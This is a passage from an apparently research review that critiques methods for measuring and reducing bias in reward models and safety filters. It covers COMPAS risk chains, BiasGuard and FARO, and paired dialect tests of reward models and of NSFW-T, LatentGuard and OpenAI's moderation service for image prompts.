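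The paper gives two chains of reasoning about the same defendant. The first describes age, race and sex as neutral factors, cites the lack of prior charges, and ends with "low risk". Its four steps score 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92, for a mean of 0.931. The second starts by linking a 21-year-old Black man to higher reoffending rates, a step that scores 0.41, and ends with "high risk". Its mean is 0.699. The first chain's weight is e^((0.931 − 0.699)/τ) times the second's, where τ is the temperature. The table shows this ratio at the four temperatures that Hall and colleagues tried. The last column is based on the assumption that each of the 32 chains has one of these two mean scores, and that all the higher-scoring chains give one answer and the rest give the other.

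| Temperature | Weight of the fairer chain relative to the other | Fairer chains needed to win the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 14 of 32 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 12 of 32 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 8 of 32 |
| 0.01 | about 12 billion | 1 of 32 |

At 0.2, the setting for the main experiments, a fair-sounding minority can overrule a majority three times its size.

### Results in three new settings

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the reasoning chains in the main experiments. Hall and colleagues compared their weighted vote with a single chain, a majority vote over the same 32 chains, and a prompt that told the model to avoid bias.

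| Test set | Decision | Groups compared | Reported change with the fairness reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | High or low risk of reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | False positive gap down 25–75%, accuracy maintained |
| Civil Comments | Keep or remove a comment | Comments that mention different religions or sexual orientations | Gaps down by up to 40%, accuracy up about 4 points |
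| Bias in Bios | Which of four occupations a person has | Men and women | Gap down more than 20%, no significant loss of accuracy |

The weighted vote had smaller gaps than both the single chain and the majority vote in every setting. All these differences had p < 0.01 in a bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data. The majority vote sometimes widened the gaps, so the improvement did not come from sampling more chains. The fairness prompt narrowed some gaps but greatly reduced accuracy.

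The remaining gaps can be large. Hall and colleagues define the equalized odds gap as the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates, so it can reach 200 percentage points. For comments about Christians and Muslims, the gap started above 60 points and fell by more than 10. Even a 40% cut, the largest they report for Civil Comments, would leave it above 36 points, so a platform using this system would still treat the two kinds of comments very differently.

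All the training chains came from Llama models, so Hall and colleagues also tested the reward model on reasoning by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer, using COMPAS and Bias in Bios. The gender gap on Bias in Bios fell by about a third, and most of the accuracy gain from majority voting remained. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the equalized odds gap shrank, but the equal opportunity gap was larger than under majority voting.

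The positive prediction in COMPAS is "high risk". The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants therefore narrowed, while the gap in the share of actual reoffenders the system identified widened. A court that cares most about people wrongly labeled high-risk might accept that trade-off. But the tool's model card lists both gaps as reduced "across all tasks", so the court would not learn from it that the second gap had widened.

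Hall and colleagues also changed the temperature, from 0.2 for Llama to 0.01 for Mistral, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives a reason. Their temperature experiments with Llama may explain the choice. Going from 0.2 to 0.01 narrowed the gaps further on COMPAS and Bias in Bios, the two datasets on which they ran Mistral, but not on Civil Comments. If they chose 0.01 after seeing test results, the Mistral figures are probably too favorable. There may be an innocent explanation, but they still did not test the method on the new model with all its settings fixed. At 0.01, the vote depends almost entirely on the top-scoring chains, because a chain that scores 0.05 below the best one gets less than a hundredth of its weight. Someone using a third model would need labeled cases of their own to choose the temperature.

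### What the test sets measure

The three settings resemble bail, moderation and hiring less than their names suggest. ProPublica, an American news organization, built the COMPAS data from the risk scores of over 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and from records of who faced new charges within two years. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing mistake left too large a share of reoffenders in the data. If the extra reoffenders were otherwise typical, the mistake would change the prevalence of reoffending, and therefore the accuracy, but not the false positive or false negative rates.

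Charges are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the white defendants counted as false positives did reoffend, and error rates that look equal in the data would actually differ. *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique of such datasets, concludes that they are poorly suited to comparing fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) still uses COMPAS to compare its results with earlier work, but notes that the dataset lacks reliable ground truth.

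Civil Comments consists of comments from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Its group labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which tests a statistical method on the same comments, notes that the toxicity need not be aimed at the group mentioned. A smaller gap therefore means that comments about Muslims and Christians are treated more evenly, but it is little evidence of how evenly Muslim and Christian users are treated.

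Bias in Bios is the furthest from its supposed use, hiring. It holds more than 390,000 biographies with each person's occupation and gender, and the model predicts the occupation from the biography. The data includes no job applications and no record of who would have done a job well. A hiring system that undervalued women's experience could still identify their occupations correctly.

The tasks were new, but many of the stereotypes had already appeared in the training questions. BBQ has templates about Black people and drugs, Muslims and terrorism, and girls and mathematics. All the training and test data are in English, and Hall and colleagues say they cannot conclude how the model would do in other cultures. Parrish and colleagues similarly warn that BBQ is unlikely to be a valid measure of bias in very different kinds of text. The results therefore support transfer between tasks within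 one society, but not transfer to, say, caste in India or reasoning in French. The model card also lists "high-stakes decisions" as out of scope, which surely covers bail.

### How good the labels were

The reward model learned about bias entirely from labels produced by GPT-4o-mini. To check these labels, three of the paper's authors each labeled 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs 75% of the time on average, and the three agreed with each other 88% of the time.

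Much of the 75% agreement could be due to chance, because most steps are unbiased. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Average kappa was 0.61 between the human raters but only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and a human. For one of the three raters, it was 0.07. The 75% agreement and the kappa of 0.23 imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement with GPT-4o-mini. Hall and colleagues call the agreement substantial, which seems generous. The human raters had also designed the project together, so they may have agreed with each other more than outsiders would have.

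GPT-4o-mini and the human raters disagreed in some recurring ways. GPT-4o-mini flagged steps for merely mentioning a group, even when they repeated a fact from the question, and it called some incoherent steps biased when the human raters did not. It also missed implied bias and accepted stereotyped details that the reasoning model had invented.

Flagging text merely because it mentions a group resembles the early Perspective models' mistake with the word "gay", but the reward model doesn't seem to repeat that mistake fully. The step that called race a neutral factor scored 0.97, the highest in its chain, while steps that asserted a link between race and reoffending scored around 0.4. These few printed examples show that the model isn't simply reacting to a word, but they can't establish how it treats group names in general.

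The softmax also gives some protection because, as in reward training, it cancels out any penalty shared by every candidate. Mentioning a group therefore affects the result only when some chains do it and those chains tend to reach a different answer from the rest.

The noisy labels for single steps were still good enough to be useful. Hall and colleagues trained other reward models for comparison, including one that learned from BBQ's answer key and judged whole chains instead of steps. That model increased both gaps on COMPAS, so the model trained on step labels apparently learned something from them that the cleaner answer key did not provide. An untrained Llama model prompted for bias scores did worse than the step-trained model on both fairness and accuracy.

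### Fairer-sounding reasoning and fairer decisions

The reward model's only input is the text a language model writes, so it has no information about how often the resulting decisions are wrong for each group. Hall and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's written explanation is often not its real reason for an answer. Suppose a language model rates Black defendants as riskier but writes only about their prior charges. All 32 chains would sound fair and get similar weights, and the biased answer would be selected. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is less likely to detect bias that is visible only in statistical patterns.

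A high score also does not mean that the reasoning is sound. In the pair of chains above, the winning one describes the defendant as a juvenile, in a step that scored 0.90, while the other gives his age as 21. Both describe the same person, so at least one is wrong.

Averaging the step scores also fails to account for how much each step contributed to the answer. In a second pair, both chains include the claim that Black defendants reoffend more often. One chain bases its decision mainly on other grounds, while the other uses the claim in its conclusion, yet their scores are almost identical, at 0.744 and 0.745. Harmless extra steps can also raise the average without making the decision any fairer. A chain with one step at 0.4 and three at 0.9 averages 0.78, and four more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 0.84.

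However, Hall and colleagues measured decisions, not just the tone of the reasoning, and the error gaps between groups narrowed on three datasets not used in training. That would be a surprising coincidence if the scores had nothing to do with fair outcomes.

A gap can also shrink because the system flags fewer items from everyone, even if it has learned nothing about fairness. Suppose a moderation system flags 80% of the toxic comments and 50% of the harmless ones about one religion, and 50% and 20% about another. Each rate differs by 30 points, so the equalized odds gap, which adds the two differences, is 60 points. Cancelling half of the flags at random lowers the rates to 40% and 25% for the first religion and 25% and 10% for the second, which halves the gap to 30 points. If 8% of the comments about each religion are toxic and each religion gets the same number of comments, accuracy also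 rises, from 65% to 78.5%.

Chains that score as fairer may well just be more lenient. In the paper's example from Civil Comments, the chain in favor of keeping the comment scores 0.94 and the one in favor of removing it scores 0.78. But leniency can't explain all the results. With 45% reoffenders, roughly the share in the COMPAS data, the same coin toss would lower accuracy from 65% to 60%, yet accuracy on COMPAS held up. Bias in Bios has nothing to flag. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, and the doubt is greatest for Civil Comments, where accuracy rose along with fairness. Hall and colleagues report accuracy and gaps but not each group's error rates, which would show how much of the improvement is leniency. A user who repeats the test should record all four rates.

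The COMPAS experiment also lacks an obvious comparison with a prompt that omits the defendant's race. The printed chains discuss race because the prompt supplied it, and a court could remove it. Other details, such as the number of prior arrests, might still carry some of the same information. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the reward model adds once race is removed from the prompt.

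### Written rules and constrained training

Two other designs try to make the standard of fairness more explicit. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) labels a text biased or unbiased after reasoning through written definitions of bias and seven rules drawn from social science. Under one rule, a text that repeats a prejudice in order to reject it is unbiased, which addresses Perspective's trouble with counter-speech.

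BiasGuard was trained in two stages. First, a larger model wrote reasoning that followed the rules, and a 14-billion-parameter model learned from these examples. The smaller model then produced several answers for each text, and further training made the reasoning behind correct answers more likely than the reasoning behind wrong ones. The training texts came from ToxiGen and RedditBias, a set of Reddit comments. BiasGuard was not trained on the other three test sets below. Figures are accuracy in percent.

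| Tool | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen's own classifier | 90.3 | 53.5 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 68.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| BiasGuard | 73.2 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

ToxiGen's classifier did very well on its own dataset and badly on the others. BiasGuard's results varied much less between datasets. But much of the benefit came from the rules, since adding them to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on all five datasets and cut its over-flagging on SBIC from 40% to 6%. GPT-4o with the rules also beat BiasGuard on SBIC.

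A user can read the rules and decide whether they fit the new setting, which is impossible with a score learned from unexplained labels. A restaurant review website, for example, would have to drop the rule that treats subjective words such as "bad" and "better" as signs of bias. BiasGuard offers no formal guarantee. Its training rewarded agreement with the datasets' labels, which assumes that those labels are right, and Fan and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the reasoning. They also report no error rates by group, so a steady overall accuracy could hide a large gap between groups.

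Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do offer a guarantee. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model on pairs of answers in the usual way but adds a limit on how far groups may differ:

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

L is the ordinary loss on the pairs, φ stands for the model's parameters, and C measures how far the differences between groups exceed the limit. The penalties λ rise while the differences exceed the limit, so training has to reduce them as well as the loss. In the simplest version, the model must give the human-preferred answer the same average probability of winning in every group. Other versions require equal averages separately for correctly and wrongly ranked pairs, or among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

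Choi and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining difference between groups is at most

$$\rho + c_1 R\,T^{-1/2} + c_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$$

Here ρ is the error left by imperfect optimization, R caps the penalties, T is the number of training rounds, and c₁ and c₂ are factors the proof leaves unspecified. More computation reduces the first two terms. The third depends on n, the number of examples from the smallest group, and halving this term takes four times as many of those examples. If a developer has 100,000 pairs but only 200 from the smallest group, n is 200.

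The bound makes strong assumptions about the data. Hall and colleagues' model needs a group label for every pair during training, though none when it is in use. The bound covers only the population that the training pairs came from, so it doesn't extend to a new setting with other texts or groups. It also assumes that the human preferences are correct. If annotators in every group preferred the same stereotyped answer, a reward model could satisfy the constraint by preferring that answer equally often for everyone. The proof also has a gap, since one step relies on convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

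The evidence outside the guarantee is encouraging but uneven. Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM, a collection of preferences with demographic information about the people who gave them, and tested on BBQ. For questions with too little information to answer, BBQ's bias score is 0 when a model shows no consistent lean and 100 when every answer follows the stereotype. For Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the simplest constraint but only to 13.0 under equalized odds, with accuracy nearly unchanged. Equalized odds also improved this score the least for the two other models they tried.

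A second test used the reward models to pick the least toxic of ten replies to prompts that mention many kinds of people. Equalized odds did best for two of the three models. Detoxify scored the replies, so the test used much the same concept of toxicity as Perspective. A developer who chose a constraint using only the BBQ results would probably have rejected the one that reduced toxicity most for Gemma.

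## The same text in two dialects: tests of reward models and safety filters

The Civil Comments experiment compared comments about Muslims with different comments about Christians, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. A paired test removes this problem. The tester rewrites a text in another dialect, keeping its meaning, and runs the filter on both versions. If the meaning is the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the wording.

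Pairs also make the test less dependent on labels. Annotators may label AAL too harshly, as Sap and colleagues found, and a filter that repeats their errors will look accurate when scored against their labels. But if the filter flags a sentence in AAL and passes the same sentence in Standard American English, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, and the tester needs labels only to decide which.

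### Writing the second version

One way to produce the second version is to apply rules from linguistics, such as dropping "is" where AAL speakers may drop it. *VALUE* (2022) has rules for 11 features of AAL, each checked by fluent speakers. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 English dialects and 189 features. Rules are easy to apply and consistent, but VALUE applies as many as it can in order to stress-test models. Real speakers choose how much dialect to use, so the generated text can be grammatical but unlike anything a person would write.

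A language model can also do the rewriting. *EnDive* (2025) gives the model a few examples of a dialect and asks for a translation. Native speakers rated 120 of these translations well for meaning, fluency and formality. However, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) advise against this in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, citing evidence that language models exaggerate dialect features and imitate social groups the way outsiders would. *DialectLLM* (2026) also reports that even leading models struggle to write natural-sounding dialect.

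Human rewrites sound more natural, but they tend to change more than the dialect. In one widely used collection, crowdworkers rewrote 2,019 AAL tweets in Standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had been told to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and remove emoticons. Some workers also removed swear words they had been told to keep, and in more than 10% of pairs the AAL version contained more swearing than the Standard American English version. A filter that reacts only to swearing would seem biased against AAL on these pairs.

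### Checking the meaning

The check that takes the least effort uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.92 between the AAL tweets and their rewrites, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But Standard American English with some letters swapped scored 0.96 against the original. The check can catch a rewrite that describes something else, but probably not one that is slightly ruder.

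Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, checked their translations by translating them back. One language model translated the prompts into five dialects, another returned them to Standard American English, and the results were compared with the originals. Because both texts are in Standard American English, a scorer's own dialect bias can't distort the comparison. OpenAI's moderation service made the same decision on 98.9% of the pairs. However, translating back can undo errors in the dialect version. If that version was cruder than the original and the second model restored neutral wording, the check would not detect the problem.

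*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) adds judgments from native speakers. The project had a language model translate 17,495 real AAL tweets into Standard American English and then back into AAL. This worked for all but 16, and three AAL speakers judged 2,000 of the results. The project then tested how often a language model assigns different sentiments to a tweet and its Standard American English translation. A stricter measure counts only pairs where the original tweet and the back-translation get the same label and the speakers found the back-translation natural. For Gemma-3, a Google model, the labels differed between dialects for 15.1% of all pairs and 13.4% of the stricter set, so bad translation explains little of the difference for this model. The stricter measure may even understate the effect of dialect, because it discards borderline tweets whose labels change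 easily, and dialect is most likely to matter for those tweets.

### Why McNemar's test suits pairs

Suppose a filter reads 400 harmless sentences, each in two dialects. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged in Standard American English | Passed in Standard American English | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in AAL | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Passed in AAL | 8 | 342 | 350 |
| Total | 38 | 362 | 400 |

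The false positive rate is 12.5% in AAL and 9.5% in Standard American English. The sentences are paired, and 372 of the 400 pairs got the same decision in both dialects. Only the 28 discordant pairs, where the decisions differ, can show which dialect the filter treats worse. An ordinary test for two proportions ignores the pairing and treats the data as 800 unrelated sentences. It gives p = 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference.

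McNemar's test uses just those pairs. If dialect made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs flagged only in AAL and c flagged only in Standard American English, the test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20-8}{\sqrt{28}} = 2.27$$

This gives p = 0.023, so the same data are now fairly good evidence of a difference. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, recommends the test for the same reason when two classifiers have judged the same cases.

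The test has several versions, and the choice matters when there are few discordant pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, was so conservative that it would miss many real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%. In the example above, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.036 and the mid-p version gives 0.024.

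A low p-value doesn't mean that the difference is large. With thousands of pairs, even a difference of one percentage point can be significant.

### Seventeen reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran paired tests on 17 reward models. They started from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. They removed items with computer code, which translation would break, leaving 1,843. They translated all three texts into AAL using VALUE's grammar rules and another set of rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Then they counted how often each model still scored the better answer higher.

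All 17 models did worse on the AAL version, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was significant for 12 of them under McNemar's test, after a correction for 17 tests. Higher accuracy in Standard American English did not guarantee a smaller drop. The most accurate model fell from 89% to 85%, while one with 74% lost only one point. In one conversation, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. One model scored a sympathetic, helpful answer higher than a flat refusal when the conversation was in Standard American English, but scored the refusal higher when it was in AAL.

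Dialect may not explain the whole drop. Rule-based translation can make both answers clumsier and harder to tell apart, and Mire and colleagues did not run a control using Standard American English that had been degraded to the same extent. They also assumed that the answer people preferred in the original would still be better after translation, which a small manual check supported. A 4-point loss is modest, and a developer might well accept it for some uses if it were the only problem.

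### A preference that depends on who wrote the pairs

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models score a text lower because it is in AAL. They compared each answer's score with that of its translation and reported Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a measure of spread. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. A positive value means that the model scores the Standard American English version higher on average.

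On the rule-translated answers, all 17 models preferred Standard American English, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. Mire and colleagues then repeated the test on 2,365 human-written pairs, consisting of the 2,019 tweets and another 346 texts from online sources and transcribed speech. On these pairs, six models significantly preferred Standard American English, nine significantly preferred AAL, and two showed no significant preference. The average d over the 17 models was 0.68 on the rule-translated pairs and −0.07 on the human-written ones. Six of the models show how little the two results have to do with each other:

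| Reward model | Accuracy in Standard American English | Change in AAL (points) | d, rule-translated pairs | d, human-written pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 88% | −5 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
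| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 70% | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

A developer who used the rule-translated pairs to choose the model with the least dialect bias would have picked Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. On the human-written pairs, that model had the strongest preference for Standard American English of all 17 models.

Mire and colleagues put more weight on the rule-translated result because those texts resemble the prompts and answers that reward models normally score. The human-written texts are mostly tweets, which the researchers had to score with an empty prompt. This probably explains some of the difference between the two results. But a dialect classifier rated the translated answers about 0.10 for AAL and 0.60 for the English of white Americans, almost the same as before translation, whereas it rated the human-written AAL texts 0.39 and 0.34. The classifier learned from tweets and may be unreliable on long chatbot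 answers, but these figures suggest that the reward models were reacting strongly to text that doesn't much resemble AAL.

Another possible explanation is that reward models prefer original text to rewrites, since rewriting tends to make text more awkward. The rewritten version is the AAL one in the first dataset and the Standard American English one in the tweets, so this preference would favor Standard American English in the first dataset and AAL in the tweets. It can't fully explain the results, because six models preferred Standard American English in both. The triplets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* would help to settle the question, because each contains an original AAL tweet and a machine-made version in the same dialect. If a reward model scored the machine-made version much lower, the difference would measure the effect of rewriting alone.

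Synthetic pairs can understate dialect bias, although Mire's results might suggest that they exaggerate it. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), AAL speakers rewrote prompts from reasoning tests to make ReDial, a set of 1,216 pairs. Language models did worse on the AAL prompts than on the originals, and artificially inserting AAL features into the originals caused a smaller drop in performance. So a tester can't correct a synthetic result by assuming that it is always too high or too low. Synthetic pairs are useful for finding possible problems with little effort, but to estimate the size or even the direction of a preference, a tester needs some pairs that speakers of the dialect wrote for the kind of text the filter will process.

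In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the prompt and the answer separately. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models preferred an answer in Standard American English, with an effect of 0.34 to 0.85. Because this penalty applies only to AAL answers, it would not cancel out in reward training and would make them rarer. It is less obvious whether that harms users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard American English. A lower score for an AAL reply could therefore match what some users want, though no user would want a model to miss the better answer to their question. The experiment also used the rule-translated texts, so the effect could be smaller with natural AAL.

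### When the preferred dialect changes with the task

Yang's study checked this with prompts that AAL speakers wrote. It used a modified version of ReDial and ten reward models from three developers. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the Standard American English prompt and once after the AAL prompt. The average difference in score was significant for eight of the ten models, but its direction depended on the task.

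| Task | Average score difference | Dialect with the higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 0.43 | Standard American English |
| Math | 0.04 (not significant) | Neither |
| Logic | 0.08 | AAL |
| Planning | 0.14 | AAL |

The averages combine models with different scoring scales, so they can't show that the effect is, say, three times as large for algorithms as for planning. But combining scales doesn't explain the change in direction, because each of the ten models favored one dialect on some tasks and the other dialect on others. The pooled effects were all small (d ≤ 0.25). Training can also reverse the direction. Among one developer's models, a base version favored Standard American English by an average of 0.41, but after further training to follow instructions, it favored AAL by 0.19.

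Only the prompt changed in this experiment, so most of these differences would cancel out in reward training. But a developer who filtered conversations with a fixed threshold would lose AAL conversations about algorithms and keep extra AAL conversations about planning. A test that averaged over all tasks might show almost no bias.

Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a fixed question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments that occur only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those that occur only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". So a test based on a list of dialect words could give the opposite result from one based on whole texts. But "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, and the two lists don't match in meaning, so this is weak evidence of a preference for AAL.

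### Three image filters that fail in different ways

Kim, Choi and Kim tested filters that read a user's request to an image generator and decide whether to block it. They began with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. The language model GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into five dialects using the EnDive method, bringing the total to 27,696. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate, in percent.

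| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 71.6 / 15.6 | 37.3 / 3.8 | 30.0 / 0.2 |
| AAL | 88.1 / 32.4 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 26.9 / 0.1 |
| Chicano English | 76.1 / 43.8 | 45.2 / 2.8 | 28.2 / 0.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 74.1 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 8.6 | 28.5 / 0.3 |
| Indian English | 69.4 / 15.7 | 34.6 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 0.2 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2 / 8.0 | 41.7 / 6.5 | 25.4 / 0.2 |

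NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English (a variety that developed in contact with Spanish), and 8.0% in Jamaican English. "Non-standard dialect" is therefore too broad a category for a test, because an average over the five dialects would hide these differences.

NSFW-T's two rates rose by nearly the same amount for AAL. They differ by 56 points in both AAL and Standard American English, which suggests that the filter separates harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in both dialects but gives AAL higher scores overall. A higher threshold for AAL might fix that, if the filter could tell which prompts were in AAL. For Chicano English the difference falls to 32 points, so a new threshold would help less.

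The main problem with LatentGuard for AAL users is its false positive rate, which was 8.1% in AAL and 3.8% in Standard American English. LatentGuard also caught more of the harmful prompts in AAL (52.4%) than in Standard American English (37.3%). Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" these prompts, but the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

OpenAI's service, by contrast, almost never flagged harmless prompts, but it missed more harmful ones in every dialect than in Standard American English, although the change for Indian English was not significant. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 points for AAL and 4.6 for Jamaican English. In a smaller test in other languages, it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. But the service already missed 70% of the harmful prompts in Standard American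 English. One likely reason is that many of the prompts calmly describe a harmful picture, while a text moderation tool is built to detect harmful language. A developer choosing between the three filters should probably worry about that mismatch before the dialect gap.

Safeguards inside the image generator can add their own bias. Kim and colleagues tested PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the generator's internal representation of the prompt. It pushed the image well away from the request for 20% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 40% to 50% in the five dialects. The figure for Indian English was 40%, although none of the three text filters had treated it worse on harmless prompts. Another safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, did this for less than 1% of prompts in every dialect. The measure is crude because an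 image can drift from the request for other reasons, but a system with several filters needs a test of each one.

### Separating dialect from unfamiliar text

A filter might react to dialect only because its training data contained little of it, in which case it would react the same way to any unusual text, including text with typos. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the Standard American English prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each altered prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by the embedding model CLIP. They repeated this with five sets of random typos and subtracted the average effect of the typos from the effect of dialect.

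| Filter and rate | Dialect | Change with dialect (points) | Change with matched typos | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T, false positives | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
| NSFW-T, false positives | AAL | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| LatentGuard, false positives | AAL | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| OpenAI, true positives | AAL | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| OpenAI, true positives | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

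For NSFW-T, typos had almost no effect on harmless prompts, so general unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the extra flags. The results are less clear for the other two filters, because typos alone produced about 70% of LatentGuard's increase in false positives for AAL and about 60% of the OpenAI service's loss on Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to dialect and not to noise in general, which fits the NSFW-T results much better than the others.

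Studies of language models have found the same pattern as NSFW-T. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) altered about half the words in standard German texts. For nearly every trait it tested, the models associated the dialect texts with negative qualities more strongly than the altered standard texts. In Yang's experiments, AAL prompts lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.1 points, while typos and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

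The typo control has two limits. The distances come from CLIP, but NSFW-T uses a different language model, DistilBERT, and two prompts that are equally unusual for CLIP may not be equally unusual for DistilBERT. Typos also leave the tone unchanged. Several of the harmless Chicano English translations that Kim and colleagues print contain "lil" or "and stuff", which are informal in many kinds of English, so NSFW-T may be reacting to casual writing in general. In their audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot, Harvey and colleagues tested each question in six varieties of English and also varied its formality, from normal text to lowercase, then without punctuation, then with typos. A filter test could similarly check for the effect of casual writing by including a casual Standard American English version of each prompt.

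The evidence that translation preserved meaning is also weakest for Chicano English. The harmless prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their translations, barely above the 0.56 between two different prompts from the same category. In the round-trip check, an automatic judge clearly confirmed the same content for 93.2% of these prompts, the lowest figure for any dialect. Almost all the rest were unclear rather than plainly different, so changed meaning is unlikely to explain a 28-point increase. But no native speaker read the translations, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that the translations represent how any community writes.

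### Retraining on balanced data

To find the cause of the extra flags, Kim and colleagues retrained the model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. They varied the share of dialect prompts but kept the total number of prompts the same, and they put all versions of a prompt in either the training set or the test set.

| Share of training data in Standard American English | Average false positive gap (points) | Accuracy on the worst group |
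| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 11.47 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 84.6% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 99.5% |
| One sixth (all six varieties equal) | 0.00 | 99.95% |

The model trained only on Standard American English was 95% accurate overall, a figure that did little to reveal the gap. Results at the two most unbalanced settings varied widely between the ten training runs. The gap at 100% had a standard deviation of 7 points, so some runs must have been much fairer than others by chance.

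When dialect prompts were only 0.5% of the data, showing them to the model more often reduced the gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. A more elaborate method, which also trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group is doing worst, reduced it to 2.93, so nearly all the benefit came from showing the prompts more often. Kim and colleagues consider a fully balanced dataset impractical for dialects with little written data, and their results suggest it may not be necessary. Raising the share of dialect prompts to 1% nearly closed the gap. In a training set of roughly 4,150 prompts, that is about 40 dialect prompts, or eight per dialect.

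That number is surprisingly small, and the test may have been too easy. The harmless prompts began as photo captions, which GPT-5.4 expanded into lists of keywords about lighting and camera settings. The harmful prompts came from a separate benchmark. A classifier could learn to tell the two sources apart by style without learning much about harm, which would likely produce accuracy close to 100%. Translation into a dialect often turns the keyword lists into something closer to ordinary sentences. A model that relied on style would then start flagging harmless prompts, and a few dialect examples would be enough to correct it.

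GPT-5.4 translated both the training and test prompts, so the retrained filter may have learned how GPT-5.4 writes Chicano English, which is not necessarily how Chicano English speakers write. Balanced training is still a sensible first step, since it takes few resources and needs no change to the filter's design. A developer who tries it should use test prompts that differ from the training prompts in both source and content. Speakers of each dialect should write the test prompts, using the same style for the harmless and harmful ones.

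## Stereotype tests of high-ranking reward models

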